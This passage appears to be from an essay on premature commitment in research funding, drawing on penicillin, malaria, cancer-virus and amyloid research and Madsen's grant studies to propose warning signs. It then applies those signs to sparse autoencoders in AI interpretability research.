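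Much of the science behind penicillin was ready before the American programme began. Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and by 1941 a team at Oxford had used an extract of it to cure infected mice and treat a few patients. The main problem left was producing enough penicillin, and researchers could try another strain of mould or way of feeding it and measure whether the yield improved.

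During the Second World War, many American and British chemists tried to synthesize penicillin while disagreeing about its structure, and they had no practical method when the war ended. Dorothy Hodgkin determined the structure with X-rays in 1945, but a full synthesis took another twelve years, so uncertainty about the structure was only part of the difficulty. Still, the effort to produce penicillin by fermentation, which had the same deadline and also had a generous budget, succeeded and needed no new theory.

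Malaria researchers also started with a good deal of knowledge. Before 1900, scientists had identified the parasite and shown that mosquitoes carry it. Researchers already had quinine and some synthetic drugs, though they did not understand well how these worked. They could test thousands of compounds on infected animals, try the best ones on people, and check blood samples to see whether the parasites had gone. As with Liebig's fertilisers, a reliable test was more useful than a complete theory would have been.

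The NCI's chemotherapy programme shows that mass testing alone isn't enough. Wade reported that the programme had spent about $330 million since 1955 under the unwritten motto "Nothing too stupid to test", but had still missed many of the more useful cancer drugs. One likely reason is that mouse tumours were a poorer guide to human cancer than blood samples were to malaria.

Vannevar Bush, who directed the wartime research office, emphasised that many wartime advances relied on basic research from before the war. An agency that copies the wartime model in a young field may have little earlier work to draw on. Cassius Van Slyke, who set up the NIH's grants programme after the war, added that wartime researchers often had to pass up promising side paths.

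### The amyloid hypothesis

Research on Alzheimer's disease is a harder case, because scientists still disagree about whether the field committed to one theory too early. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta and tangles of another protein, tau. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which took its best-known form in 1992, a build-up of amyloid comes first and leads to the tangles, the death of brain cells and dementia.

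The best early evidence came from genetics. Some families have mutations that increase amyloid-beta or change its form, and members who inherit them usually develop Alzheimer's in middle age. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene the body uses to make amyloid, and they also often develop the disease early. So researchers in the 1990s had good reason to think that amyloid could start the disease. They didn't know whether it also started the much more common form that begins in old age, or whether removing it would help someone who was already ill.

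For about two decades, one drug after another failed in trials to slow the disease. Many older people also turned out to have plaques without dementia. Researchers with other theories complained that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis dominated grant panels and journals. The supporters answered that the drugs had removed too little amyloid or had reached patients too late. Almost any theory can be defended this way after a failed trial, so the defence is weak unless supporters say beforehand how much amyloid a drug must remove, and at what stage of the disease.

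Later trials gave the defence considerable support. The antibody lecanemab removed much of the amyloid from people with early Alzheimer's. In an eighteen-month trial of 1,795 people, those on a placebo worsened by 1.66 points on an 18-point scale, and those on lecanemab worsened by 1.21, or 27% less. A trial of another antibody, donanemab, also found slower decline. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice such a small benefit.

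These results make it hard to dismiss amyloid as a harmless by-product, but they fit about equally well whether amyloid is the main cause or one of several. They also can't show what research on tau or inflammation would have achieved with more of the money. A funder in 1995 would have been right to back amyloid heavily, but had much weaker grounds for treating rival explanations of the common form of the disease as distractions.

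### Concentrated funding without a central plan

Funding can concentrate on a few subjects even if no agency decides that it should. Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, linked British and Danish grants to their recipients' publications. In Britain, a tenth of 858 research topics received almost 44% of the money, and a quarter received about 70%. In Denmark, seven of 39 disciplines received 70%. The top fifth of Danish grant holders received 75% of the funding. If the comparison includes an estimated 15,000 researchers who could have won grants, the top fifth received 90%.

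Madsen also followed British topics over time. Topics that began in the top quarter for funding had a median rank at the 71st percentile a year later and about the 73rd in the four years after that. Those that began in the bottom quarter stayed near the 15th. Madsen considers this distribution stable. Well-funded topics did keep an advantage, but a median below the 75th percentile means that more than half had dropped out of the top quarter. Funding from five years earlier made little difference, so popularity may come in cycles.

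In *The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice*, Madsen examined 65,000 grants from the two countries to see what happens when funders choose the themes. The best-funded researchers mostly worked on the best-funded topics. Targeted schemes and investigator-led grants funded overlapping research, and private funders had priorities similar to those of the public councils. An agency could therefore launch a targeted call to broaden a field and end up paying for much the same work that investigator-led grants fund. The overlap doesn't show that targeting caused the lack of variety, since researchers may submit the same project to whichever scheme is open.

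These figures show funding by topic, and researchers within a well-funded topic may be testing several theories. Diabetes received 11% of the Danish funding for research on diseases, but that share doesn't show how many explanations of diabetes the money supported. To detect an early commitment to one theory, an agency has to check how the funding within a topic is divided among theories.

### Three warning signs

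The first thing to watch is which theories students choose to work on. Established scientists may defend an old theory for years, while a student can choose whatever offers a job and a quick result. Fujimura's immunology student changed subjects because of the funding, not because immunology had been refuted. An agency could count new doctoral projects on each theory every year. If a rival's share falls from 30% to 10% without any experimental evidence against it, money or convenience probably caused some of the decline. But students may also be quick to recognise a better theory, as many who chose oncogenes were, so the count can't show that they made a mistake.

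A second sign is that negative results stop appearing. Suppose a theory is true and each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting its effect. Twenty experiments should produce about four failures, and the chance of twenty successes in a row is only about 1%. A literature with twenty successes and no failures therefore suggests that researchers are leaving out some results, even if the theory is right. They may fear for their grants, as Wade's sources did, or find failures hard to publish. The calculation doesn't apply if the experiments almost always succeed, so the agency also has to ask whether any of them could have produced evidence against the theory.

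The virus programme acknowledged some failures. The memoir *Steve Oroszlan* describes a survey of cancer patients that found no evidence implicating adenoviruses, after which the group switched to another kind of virus. Dropping one suspected virus was easy because the programme could study another instead. Evidence against viruses in general would have been much less welcome. Published failures are therefore most reassuring when they threaten the assumption behind the whole programme.

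The third sign, reviewers who all come from one school, is the easiest to check. An agency can list its reviewers and ask which theory each has worked on and who pays them. Conflicts of interest and shared beliefs need separate checks, because removing one doesn't remove the other. Huebner's panel had an obvious conflict of interest, but Zinder's more independent committee also thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers. Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove bias, since they may be right, and in a small field everyone qualified to judge a proposal may have trained in the same few laboratories.

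### Sparse autoencoders from 2023 to 2026

Researchers began to apply sparse autoencoders to language models on a large scale in 2023, and the method quickly became one of the most prominent in interpretability. By 2025 the DeepMind team was suggesting that the field had invested too much in it. Nobody seems to have published figures on the method's share of papers, researchers or money, so these judgments are informed impressions.

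There are a few partial counts. One of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was finding feature representations, the purpose of sparse autoencoders, but the list doesn't show how the money was divided. Counting the papers that mention the method would also mislead, because the total would include papers that criticise it. It would be better to have readers from two schools sort the interpretability papers from the same conferences each year. Suppose they found 60 papers on sparse autoencoders, of which 45 proposed improvements and five compared the method with a simpler rival. That breakdown would be more informative than the total, because it would show that the field was refining the method much faster than it was testing it.

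The evidence on students is just as thin. Training programmes such as MATS could help by publishing how many of their projects have used each method since 2023. The figures would need careful reading, because a newcomer who spends three months on sparse autoencoders can switch to linear probes without giving up a career. Changing methods was much harder for a laboratory equipped to grow tumour viruses.

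By contrast, within about three years of the method's rise, DeepMind's team, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Korznikov and colleagues had all published negative results that cast doubt on its basic purpose. The NCI's advisory board took nine years just to order an outside review of the virus programme. Computer experiments are much faster than animal studies, so the comparison makes interpretability look somewhat better than it should. Companies may also have unpublished failures.

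Outsiders can't easily check who reviewed the grants, since funders rarely publish their reviewers' names and never sort them by school of thought. At Coefficient Giving, two people typically approve a grant, and they can't represent every school in the field, however fair they are. The funder could instead publish which approaches its recent grants supported and let researchers from other schools say what was missing.

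On this evidence, sparse autoencoders look more like a fashion that researchers began to correct on their own than a repeat of the virus programme. The correction could still have come sooner, because DeepMind's comparison needed little more than labelled prompts and a linear probe. A funder could have asked for a similar test on a small model in 2023.
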